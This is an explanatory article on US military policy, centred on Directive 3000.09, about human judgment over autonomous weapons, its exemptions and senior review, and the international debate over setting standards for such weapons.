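# US military policy on human judgment in the use of lethal force, and the effort to set international standards for autonomous weapons

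## What it means for a human to decide to use lethal force

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The United States has used a few such weapons for decades, mostly to protect ships and bases, and its Department of Defense (the Pentagon) wants many more. For about ten years, senior Pentagon officials have told the public that a human will still take part in any decision to kill.

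In September 2016 Defense Secretary Ashton Carter told reporters that in the application of force "there will never be true autonomy", because human beings would be involved. Breaking Defense reported the remark in *Killer Robots? ‘Never,’ Defense Secretary Carter Says* (2016), where the reporter added the words "in the loop" in brackets. Seven years later Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks made a similar pledge, quoted in The Hill's *Pentagon’s new AI drone initiative seeks ‘game-changing shift’ to global defense*: "There is always a human responsible for the use of force, full stop." In January 2025 Radha Plumb, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in an interview later quoted by Futurism, "We'll always have humans involved in the decision to employ force."

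Carter and Plumb promised that a person would take part in the decision to use lethal force, while Hicks promised that a person would be responsible for the result. A commander can be responsible for a strike on a target that the commander never saw. The written policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, is looser than the public promise usually sounds. Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but that standard does not require a person to approve each target.

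Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive for its 2023 reissue, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the phrase "human in the loop" was deliberately left out of it. Senior leaders still cite a human in the loop as a requirement. Even Carter, who signed the first version in 2012 as deputy secretary, says in GZERO Media's *Ash Carter Explains How the U.S. Military Uses Autonomous Weapons* that under the directive "there will not be weapons that are autonomous". But the *Defense Primer* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service, the research office that serves Congress, says that US policy does not prohibit developing or using them.

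Carter can be read more charitably. In the 2016 interview he compared an autonomous system to a subordinate unit or a crewed aircraft, which also acts on what it finds after commanders send it out with orders. "You set things up" in advance, he said. On that view a human does make the decision, but early, so whether the public promise holds depends on which part of an attack is meant.

### The steps of an attack

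The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the targeting doctrine that the US services share, lists the steps of an attack as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the find step, a surveillance drone's camera might pick up a vehicle on a road. Fixing means identifying the vehicle and working out exactly where it is, and tracking means following it as it moves. At the target step, somebody selects it for attack, picks a weapon and checks the plan against the rules in force. Engaging means firing, and assessing means looking at what the strike did and whether to strike again. Soldiers call the whole sequence the kill chain.

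That sequence applies to targets that turn up during an operation, but many others are chosen days before. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, planners normally work 72 to 96 hours ahead, listing targets, matching weapons to them, and sometimes estimating the harm to civilians. The results go into an order covering one day of air operations. Once the overall commander has approved the missions, authority to engage passes to the crews flying them, who must still follow the order's instructions. So even when a pilot drops the bomb, the target may have been chosen three days earlier, and a dozen people may have contributed to the choice.

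A person can therefore decide at several points. The first is when someone writes the rules of engagement, which Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) describes as official directives on when, where, how and against whom forces may use force. With an autonomous weapon, part of this becomes software settings that specify the kinds of target, the area and the length of time. The next point is launch, when someone judges that the situation fits the rules and sends the weapon. After that, a person may approve each target before the weapon fires, or may only watch, with the power to veto.

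Horowitz describes cases that remove the later points of human decision one by one. In the first, a pilot fires a future air-to-air missile where the enemy is jamming all communications. A commander has authorized the use of force and the pilot has chosen to launch, but image-recognition software on the missile finds the target, and nobody can call the missile back. In the second, an uncrewed combat aircraft enters a war zone with authority to attack enemy bombers and fires when its software identifies one. The commander's approval of the mission is the last human decision before the shot. Horowitz counts both cases as involving human judgment over the use of force.

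He has a point about the missile, since pilots cannot overrule some of today's missiles after launch either. The uncrewed aircraft is a bigger step. A pilot who fires at a bomber on the radar screen has usually chosen that particular aircraft, whereas the commander of the uncrewed aircraft has approved a category of target and the software identifies which aircraft belong to it. If the software mistakes an airliner for a bomber, no person will have looked at the airliner and misidentified it.

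### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand for all this places the human in, on or out of "the loop", meaning the cycle of selecting and engaging targets.

With a human **in the loop**, the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. The Pentagon calls this a semi-autonomous weapon system. The standard example is a "fire and forget" guided missile. A soldier chooses a tank and fires, and the missile steers itself to it. The missile's extensive automation plays no part in choosing the tank.

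With a human **on the loop**, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided Gatling gun that the US Navy has used on its ships since 1980, works this way in its automatic mode. An operator normally controls it directly, but switches it to automatic when more missiles or aircraft are coming in than a person can follow. Scharre (2017), in *Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs Comments on Autonomous Weapons*, counted more than thirty countries with defensive weapons that can engage incoming threats automatically under human supervision.

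A human is **out of the loop** when the weapon needs no further permission after launch and no one supervises the engagement. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, circles over an area, searches for enemy radar signals and dives on a radar when it detects one. Harpy dates from the early 1990s, and according to Scharre, Israel had sold it to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey by 2017.

The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system includes weapons that a human supervises, because they too select targets without being told which. The labels also describe how a weapon is used as much as the weapon itself. Phalanx changes category when someone turns a switch. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. The company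 has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. A software update or a new order could alter the operator's role without any change to the airframe.

Some specialists would drop the loop vocabulary altogether. Horowitz thinks it suggests a continuous oversight that even ordinary weapons lack. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, agrees that the person's position relative to the decision is the wrong focus, and asks instead how far people keep control of the process. But DiNapoli argues for "meaningful human control", the stricter standard that many states want in a treaty, while Horowitz defends the Pentagon's long opposition to that phrase. The loop terms remain useful for sorting weapons, but much less so for judging whether the person in the loop had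 the time and information to make a decision.

### Why armed forces want autonomy

Jamming is the most immediate reason to let weapons operate with less human control. A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link, and an enemy who cuts the link usually stops the drone. This happens every day in Ukraine, and American planners expect the same in a Pacific war. One remedy is to let the weapon finish an attack that a person began. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian strike on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets, but the drones could adjust their flight and continue if they lost the signal, according to Just Security. Russia's V2U drone reportedly uses AI to find and select targets without an operator.

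Jamming can prevent a person from approving a target at the last moment, because approval requires a working communications link to the weapon. The designer has to choose whether the weapon will abort the attack or continue without human approval if it loses the link.

The older argument for letting machines decide is speed. Missiles arrive at several times the speed of sound, and a ship's crew may have only seconds to respond. General Paul Selva, then the second-ranking US military officer, described a broader version of this argument to the Senate in July 2017, as reported in Breaking Defense's *VCJCS Selva Says US Must Not Let Robots Decide Who Dies* (2017). In that version, people may be too slow to take part when machines act on machines in space and cyberspace, and an enemy willing to hand over lethal decisions could gain a large advantage. Selva called the argument "very compelling"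 but rejected its conclusion, saying it was not reasonable to put robots in charge of whether to take a human life. The speed argument is strongest for shooting down missiles and much weaker for attacking a building that planners chose three days earlier.

In 2023 Hicks launched Replicator, a plan to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023) presents it as a way to counter China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops, and to put fewer people in the line of fire. If each drone needed its own pilot, the plan would require thousands of pilots, each with a radio link. Having one person supervise a large group would require far fewer of both, but that person could give far less attention to each target.

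### The law of war, and who answers for an attack

International humanitarian law, or the law of war, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to rifles. Three of its rules matter most here. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at combatants and military objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. There is no formula for this comparison, so someone has to weigh the harm against the advantage and be able to defend the result. *Precautions* are the feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing a weapon and a time that do less harm, and calling off the attack if the facts change.

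Harpy's sensor detects only whether a signal comes from an enemy radar, which may be enough for distinction. It cannot detect whether the radar stands next to an apartment block. The person who launches the drone has to consider that beforehand, for every radar that might switch on anywhere in the search area while the drone is up. Anews notes that the operator of such a weapon may not know precisely what it will hit, or when or where. That may matter little over open sea, but over a city it is hard to see how anyone could make that judgment honestly unless the area were very small and the time very short. Calling off an attack is harder still, because someone has to be able to see what is happening and communicate with the weapon.

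Horowitz makes a similar distinction on engineering grounds. It is easier to show that a weapon can reliably recognize warships or military aircraft than individual people, and hardest to show that it can judge whether a person is a combatant.

Selva based his case for human decisions on these rules. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), US diplomats also cite them, but to argue that the world doesn't need a new rule requiring human judgment, because distinction, proportionality and precautions already require it.

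Formally, people are responsible when an attack goes wrong. Dawes (2023) quotes the Red Cross view that their duties cannot pass to a machine, an algorithm or a weapon system. In the US forces, these duties fall on the commander who authorizes an attack and the operator who carries it out. General Mahoney, nominated in 2025 for the post Selva once held, told the Senate that US personnel answer to their chain of command and to the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the armed forces, and must follow the law of war in every operation. The state is also responsible under international law for what its forces do.

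It is harder to determine who is to blame for a wrongful strike than who had a duty to prevent it. A commander who sends an untested weapon into a crowded town is clearly to blame. But if the commander took care, the tests went well, and the weapon still hit a bus, there may be no one who acted with the intent, knowledge, or at least recklessness that war crimes generally require. Dawes says there is no clear answer to who should then be held responsible. The problem is not entirely new, since ordinary weapons malfunction too, but autonomy widens the range of errors that look like decisions even though no person made them. Hicks's statement that there is "always a human responsible" establishes who reports to whom, but not whether a court could convict anyone.

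### Directives, statutes, declarations and treaties

Rules about human judgment can take several legal forms, and the same sentence carries very different weight in each.

| Form | Who makes it | Whom it binds | How it ends or changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Department directive | The defense secretary or deputy secretary | The department's own people | The department rewrites or cancels it |
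| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | The whole executive branch | Congress passes another law |
| Political declaration | Governments that choose to endorse it | Nobody, legally | A government stops following it |
| Treaty | States that join it; in the US, two-thirds of the Senate must consent | The states that joined | The parties amend it, or a state withdraws under its terms |

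Directive 3000.09 belongs in the first row. Officers and program managers inside the Pentagon cannot simply ignore it. But the officials who issue a directive can also replace it, and Horowitz noted in 2025 that the Trump administration was free to do so. Congress has passed laws that require the Pentagon to report changes to the directive, but it has not written the standard itself into law. A congressional press release carried by Capitol Releases criticizes the lack of a clear statutory framework for AI in lethal operations and says the directive's wording does not necessarily require a person to be involved at the moment of engagement.

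Internationally, the United States has pursued the approach in the third row. Its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy had 58 endorsing states by November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. The declaration is not legally binding, though a government that breaks its commitments may embarrass itself. A treaty would legally bind only the states that join, and the states most able to build these weapons could stay out.

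The main forum for a possible treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, which now has 128 parties. Its separate protocols restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and a new protocol could in principle cover them. However, the Convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal, and any new rule must be acceptable to the leading military powers.

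## Directive 3000.09: what the policy requires

Ashton Carter signed the first version of the directive on November 21, 2012. In *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Carter (2022) wrote that while conceiving it, he imagined facing news cameras the morning after an airstrike had killed innocent bystanders and telling reporters that it was tragic but the machine did it. He thought the public would rightly find that answer immoral. He also thought a rule requiring a "man in the loop" would be "technically ignorant and utterly infeasible", because these machines are meant to work faster than people and often out of contact with them. So he wanted wording that insisted on human judgment in some other form.

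Carter signed the directive when advisers wanted more autonomy and campaigners wanted a ban. In July 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had urged it to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*. Two days before Carter signed, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic released a report on the subject. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called the directive the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted it, told C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019) that it lays out a process for thinking through such weapons but leaves the overarching policy question unanswered.

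The directive had a ten-year life, and in January 2023 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Horowitz told reporters from Breaking Defense and other outlets that the new version was "not a major policy change". A June 2026 order called for another rewrite.

### Judgment and control

The directive's central rule, in paragraph 1.2.a, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Because the rule covers commanders as well as operators, the person exercising that judgment may be far from the weapon. Paragraph 1.2.b requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

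Neither edition defines "appropriate". The government's fullest explanation is *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper the United States wrote for the Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. American officials wrote that "appropriate" is "a flexible term" and that no fixed level of human judgment suits every context. The right level can vary with the weapon, the domain and type of warfare, the operational situation, and even between functions of the same weapon. They argued that less human involvement is sometimes better, citing Phalanx, the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot, which can hit incoming missiles much faster and more accurately than a human gunner. They expected the list to grow as the technology improved.

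The same paper distinguishes judgment over the use of force from control over the weapon. An operator could control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise "little, if any, judgment" by reflexively pressing a button to approve each strike the weapon recommends. Conversely, automation can take over basic tasks and give the operator more time to understand the wider situation. It can even serve human intentions by taking control away, as with an Air Force system that takes over the controls of an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns them once the danger is over.

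The button example is good evidence that an approval step isn't enough, but it doesn't show that judgment survives when that step is removed. The ground-collision system is a weaker analogy because no pilot wants to fly into a hillside, so the pilot's intention isn't in doubt. When a commander wants enemy trucks destroyed, someone or something still has to decide whether a particular truck is one of them.

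In the American view, humans still decide the conditions under which a weapon is used. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes this as broader involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" the weapon will operate. The 2018 paper gives two examples. A commander might confine a weapon to the grounds of an enemy headquarters, which would resemble firing artillery at an area that is itself a lawful target. Or the weapon's sensors might respond only to a signature that civilian objects don't have, such as the emissions of a military radar.

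Two years later, the *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) addressed the hardest case, in which a weapon engages specific targets that the operator did not know of when activating it. Under the commentaries, this is lawful if either the whole area is a military objective or the weapon can identify military objectives reliably enough. The commander has to estimate civilian harm from what is known about who will be in the area while the weapon is operating, how well its software performs, and how many real targets it is likely to meet. Possible precautions include warning civilian air traffic or shipping, monitoring the weapon, and equipping it with a self-destruct mechanism.

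So the human judgment in such a case is a forecast about an area and a period of time. The directive sets no minimum for the information or time a commander must have to make that forecast, and American diplomats have resisted any fixed minimum. According to the Lieber Institute, they again rejected the term "human control" in Geneva in March 2026 and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

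### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets once activated. In an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, a human on the loop must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

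A semi-autonomous weapon can be highly automated. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, cue them to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. The category also includes missiles that lock on to a target after launch, largely because of how crews must fire them. The seeker on such a missile covers a limited area, which the directive calls its "acquisition basket", and the crew must use tactics that maximize the probability that the basket contains only the targets they chose when the seeker switches on.

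Until 2023, nobody outside the Pentagon could be sure what the directive meant by a "specific target group", a term that determines how much target selection a machine may do. The new edition defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft, and not a general class of targets, such as every tank of one model. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary, Scharre (2023) considered this the most significant clarification in the new text. According to Just Security, it is still unclear how the Pentagon interprets the phrase in practice, and it could in theory cover a drone whose computer vision identifies a particular formation.

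Paragraph 1.1.b lists what the directive doesn't apply to:

- cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms, whether crewed or remotely operated
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides by hand, for instance with a laser or a wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

The last item was added in 2023. The law of war still applies to systems excluded from the directive, and the Pentagon separately reviews the legality of every weapon it intends to buy. But the directive's rules on judgment, testing and interfaces do not apply to these systems.

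The directive has two other limits that aren't on that list. It binds only the Department of Defense, not the CIA, which, as Human Rights Watch points out, has played an active role in armed drone operations. Horowitz also told reporters that it "does not cover" science and technology work, meaning laboratory research, early prototypes and field experiments, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023). That was a large gap in early 2023, when the Air Force's drone wingmen and the Navy's experimental uncrewed ships were at that stage. But the directive still applies before an experimental weapon can be used in combat, because it defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, whatever program it came from, and explicitly includes prototyping efforts.

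### Testing, interfaces and AI

Every weapon the directive covers, including ordinary guided missiles, must meet a long list of requirements, even if it does not need the senior review. Most public discussion of the directive concerns that review.

The directive first requires developers to check hardware and software rigorously and to test the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. They must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning unforeseen actions by the system in a complicated setting. If the weapon uses AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data. Later software changes require further testing, and the service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the design or surroundings that would make earlier results unreliable. These requirements apply to every acquisition route, including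 the fast ones that normally get less senior oversight.

The tests must give "sufficient confidence" of several things, one of which limits autonomous weapons more than anything else in the directive. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and geographic area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. The Pentagon added the geographic limit in 2023, and Scharre concludes from it that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the directive gives no figures for either limit, so a commander could intend an hour over one square kilometre or a week over a stretch of ocean.

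Directive 3000.09 defines failure broadly enough to include human error, jamming, decoys and coding mistakes. It says that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, not achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets.

The interface rules are meant to let operators make informed decisions. Trained operators must be able to understand the display readily, including which actions are theirs and which are the machine's. They also need transparent feedback on the system's state and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment. The 2018 American paper connects this emphasis to studies of accidents, including Patriot's shootdowns of friendly aircraft. Those studies found that better training and adherence to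 established procedures could have prevented many mistakes.

For weapons that use AI, the 2023 edition adds the five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. People must stay responsible for AI and exercise appropriate judgment and care (*responsible*). The department must take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias (*equitable*). The relevant staff must understand how the technology works and be able to audit it (*traceable*). Each AI capability must have well-defined uses and be tested within them (*reliable*). People must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior (*governable*). A Pentagon official quoted in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) noted that not all autonomous weapons will use AI. Phalanx was shooting at missiles by itself decades before the principles were written, and they would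 not apply to an equally simple weapon built today.

The fifth principle is the closest the directive comes to a general right of override. Writers for the Lieber Institute say the standard requires commanders and operators to keep the ability to intervene in and override system functions when necessary. This overstates the text. Only operator-supervised weapons must let someone stop an engagement in time, and the definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons without that feature.

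### The senior review

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice unless it falls under one of four exemptions. CSIS, a Washington think tank, described this requirement as "incredibly rigorous" in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

The first review comes before formal development, which for a major program starts at the point that the Pentagon calls Milestone B and for others after a preliminary design review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all have to approve. At this stage there is a design and a plan but no finished weapon, so they verify that:

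- the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment in the way the military expects to plan and use the weapon;
- engagements will stay within the intended time, area and other limits;
- the design and the concept of use together account for risks to people and things that are not targets;
- safety features and cybersecurity address the probability and consequences of failure;
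- test plans are adequate for the harm that an unintended engagement could do;
- any AI will comply with the ethical principles;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review.

The second review comes before fielding. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary, and the other two officials remain. By this point, the services must have demonstrated that the weapon, its interface, its doctrine and its training allow appropriate human judgment and lawful use. Testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. Safeguards must be in place, along with a system for monitoring changes in data, surroundings and use. Operators must have a readily understandable interface and adequate training materials, and lawyers must have finished the full legal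 review. If the officials refuse approval, the instruction on the flow chart is "Do not develop or field the system."

A permanent working group, created in 2023, supports the three officials and advises the services on whether a weapon needs the review. It includes representatives from testing, law, the AI office and the joint staff. An approved weapon has to go through both stages again if a new version falls outside the earlier approval because its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially. For weapons whose behavior depends on software, the officials must decide how much retraining amounts to a substantial difference.

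Paragraph 1.2.d contains the four exemptions. The first is for semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. The second is for operator-supervised weapons that target only materiel (equipment) and defend staffed bases, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against sudden or overwhelming attacks. The third is for operator-supervised weapons that target only materiel and defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. The fourth is for autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. Exempt weapons go through the ordinary acquisition process, where officials should document that the exemption applies.

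The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the whole review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any one of the officials who take part in it. The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for waivers. A waiver covers only the review and its approvals, so the judgment clause and the testing rules in section 3 still apply. A later law also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

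### Seven cases on the flow chart

The 2023 edition includes a one-page flow chart for program managers. The manager first checks whether an earlier approval already covers the weapon, or whether its only intended use is semi-autonomous. If neither is true, the manager works through the defensive exemptions and then the non-lethal one. A weapon that fits none of them goes to the senior review.

Take a loitering munition, a circling attack drone like Harpy, and compare it with some other systems.

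| Case | Result | Clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loitering munition sent against one tank formation that an operator has chosen | Semi-autonomous, no senior review | 1.2.d(1), with the definition of "specific target group" |
| Same munition sent against any tank of a given model in an area | Autonomous, senior review at both stages | 1.2.c |
| Supervised ship gun, in automatic mode, against incoming missiles | Autonomous, exempt | 1.2.d(2)(b) |
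| Same gun, in the same mode, against people | Autonomous, senior review at both stages | 1.2.c, since 1.2.d(2) covers only materiel |
| Jammer that selects enemy radars by itself | Autonomous, exempt | 1.2.d(4) |
| Mine | Outside the directive | 1.1.b(5) |
| Software that recommends targets to a headquarters staff | Outside the directive, unless it is part of a weapon system | 1.1.b(7) |

In the first case, the munition's software may well pick which tank to hit, but the munition isn't autonomous because the operator has already chosen the formation and any tank in it is an acceptable target. This classification holds only as long as the munition can be expected to encounter that formation and no other. If a second column of tanks enters the search area before the munition arrives, the operator's choice of formation may no longer determine what the munition hits.

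The same hardware can be used in both cases, because the difference is whether the operator chooses a formation or describes a type of target. If a company sold the munition for semi-autonomous use only, it would pass the first question on the chart. A commander who then sent it to search for a particular model of tank would violate paragraph 2.12.c, which forbids using or modifying a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions without specific approval. A munition that comes with both modes is not exempt, and the whole system needs the senior review even if its users expect to choose formations nearly all the time.

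The ship's gun is exempt from review only while someone supervises it and can stop it in time. Using its automatic mode against people takes it out of the exemption, but the directive does not forbid that use. Three officials could approve it, or the deputy secretary could waive their review. If a sailor selects each person and the gun only tracks and fires, that use is semi-autonomous. The gun still doesn't qualify for the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, which covers only weapons with no autonomous mode.

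The jammer is exempt from review even without a supervisor, because it applies no lethal or physical force and targets only equipment. The 2012 text gave "some forms of electronic attack" as the example of this exemption. A non-lethal device that chose people as its targets would need review.

Mines are the oddest exemption because they come close to meeting the directive's definition of autonomy. Once laid, a mine attacks whatever sets it off, with no further action by an operator. The drafters gave no reason for exempting mines, though treaty rules on them already existed.

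Whether the directive covers software that recommends targets depends on how the software is used. If it is part of a weapon's own fire control, cueing and ranking targets are semi-autonomous functions, and the directive's testing and interface rules apply. If it is a separate program that sends a list to a staff, it is probably not a weapon system, and so falls outside the directive even if every strike that day comes from its list. If the list feeds directly into weapons that fire without an operator's selection, the combination is an autonomous weapon. The exclusion of separate programs is serious. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a March 2026 interview with Horowitz, locates the real risks less in killer drones than in generals who trust their dashboards too much.

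### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) exempted supervised weapons for local defense from senior review, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 edition replaces that phrase with "materiel targets". Scharre considers the substance the same, and he is right about the rule. In both editions, a supervised weapon that selects humans as targets falls outside the exemption and goes to senior review, which can approve it. Readers sometimes mistake the 2012 phrase for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

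In 2012, a supervised defensive weapon could skip the review only if it protected a crewed base or was aboard the crewed platform it protected. Scharre's explanation is that people nearby have physical control and could, for example, shut the weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 edition widened the exemption by dropping that condition and allowing "networked defense", in which the weapon may be somewhere else. Breaking Defense warned that the weapon may still fire if the network fails and the remote supervisor can neither see nor give orders.

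That conclusion is open to question. An operator-supervised weapon is by definition designed to let its operator step in before unacceptable damage occurs, and a weapon that keeps firing after losing its supervisor no longer allows that. A cautious program manager would build it to stop. But the directive doesn't explicitly require this for defensive weapons, and during a missile attack there is an obvious reason to keep them firing.

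The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles was new, and it is looser than the older one because it doesn't require the attack to be sudden or overwhelming. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" is "doing a ton of work". He gave the example of a robot dog carrying supplies behind enemy lines, which could have an autonomous cannon for self-defense without senior approval. If it wandered near a tank formation, it could fight as long as it aimed at tanks. Tanks, like most trucks, boats and aircraft, usually have people in them, so a rule that the weapon may target only materiel does little to protect the people inside.

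The current directive also omits a 2012 sentence that required semi-autonomous weapons aboard uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not select and engage targets that no authorized operator had selected. This matters in practice because jamming can cut the link between a weapon and its operator. The omission probably doesn't change the result, since a drone built to choose its own targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode and needs the senior review under either edition. But engineers now have to work out the rule from the definitions.

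The waiver also became easier to request. Under the 2012 directive, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs "may request" one, which Scharre reads as requiring all three to agree. The 2023 version changed "and" to "or" and replaced the chairman with the vice chairman. It also dropped the statement that a waiver could not remove the legal review, but paragraph 2.9.c separately requires the services to carry out legal reviews of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and a waiver doesn't affect that paragraph.

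Other revisions in 2023 made the policy stricter. They added the geographic limit, the check on risks to non-targets, the repeat review for substantially modified weapons and the requirement to document exemptions. Before then, according to Scharre, nothing in the acquisition process required anyone to consider whether a weapon needed the review.

Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, argued that the overall effect of the revised directive was to speed up autonomous weapons, because the flow chart and working group give designers a road map, and someone who follows it methodically can expect approval. Scharre agrees that the changes make the process easier to follow, but he welcomes them, having seen the old version leave people unsure whom to ask. A review that nobody knows how to start may deter some programs, but it also makes it more likely that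 a weapon will get through without review, so a workable procedure seems safer.

### Human Rights Watch's objections and the Pentagon's answers

Human Rights Watch published its review of the new edition in February 2023, after a Pentagon official answered questions at a briefing for campaign groups on January 30. The organization called the directive serious but inadequate and made several complaints about its wording, some stronger than others.

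The directive's wording changed throughout from "shall", which suggests an obligation, to "will". An official said this was not an intentional change and followed the Defense Department's style guide. The guide does tell writers not to use "shall", so this point can be dropped.

A second was about the definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 wording covered force "resulting in damage to" persons or objects operators did not intend to target, and the 2023 wording covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch feared that the policy would no longer count a strike that hit its intended target but wrecked civilian infrastructure around it. The official said the aim had been to broaden the definition. Both versions also include "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", a phrase missing from the passages Human Rights Watch quoted, so most of the harm it feared is still covered.

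A more fundamental objection is that the 2023 directive removed the 2012 text's several references to "loss of control of the system". Human Rights Watch thinks "control" is a better word than "judgment" because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. The official answered that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment, and that it was "cleaner" to remove it and keep the focus on appropriate human judgment. This doesn't address the organization's complaint that the directive leaves unclear what level of judgment is appropriate, or who decides. Three named officials decide for weapons that go through the senior review, but for exempt weapons the decision is divided among the services that design them, the trainers who certify their operators and the commanders who use them.

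Human Rights Watch and Klare also object to the phrase "sufficient confidence", which appears six times in the new text and never in the old one. The 2012 testing rules were meant to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected. The new phrase is weaker, as Scharre also observes, but it may be more honest, because no test program can ensure how a complicated system will behave against an enemy who is trying to fool it. However, the directive doesn't quantify "sufficient". It makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and until those exist, reviewers have to decide case by case how much confidence is enough.

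Human Rights Watch objects mainly to the policy itself. The directive does not prohibit any weapon, as Horowitz confirmed. An autonomous weapon that targets people can go ahead with three signatures or a waiver. The clause on foreign sales refers only to existing export procedures, and the group's Mary Wareham told Breaking Defense that the directive "does nothing to curb proliferation". The group wants a national law that applies beyond the Pentagon, bans on weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, openness about reviews, and limits on waivers. The Pentagon maintains that a careful process will catch bad weapons without ruling out useful ones in advance. Outsiders could test that claim against the record of the reviews.

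### What is known about the reviews

There is little public record of how the Pentagon has used the senior review, its main safeguard for autonomous weapons. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive began, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review." Breaking Defense offered two possible explanations, either that no program had the combination of features that triggers a review or that such programs had received waivers. A third possibility is that the most autonomous projects were still experiments, which the review doesn't cover. Older defensive weapons, such as Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, would have been exempt in any case.

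After the 2023 reissue, the Pentagon stopped answering questions about its reviews of autonomous weapons. The official at the January briefing said that staff were "constantly having conversations" about which systems fell under the directive but that he could not comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* describes several more attempts to get an answer that year. Horowitz gave much the same reply in the summer. In August a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy said, "We have started that process", and added that the details were "not unclassified". In September a spokesperson refused to comment on any particular weapon, without explaining why.

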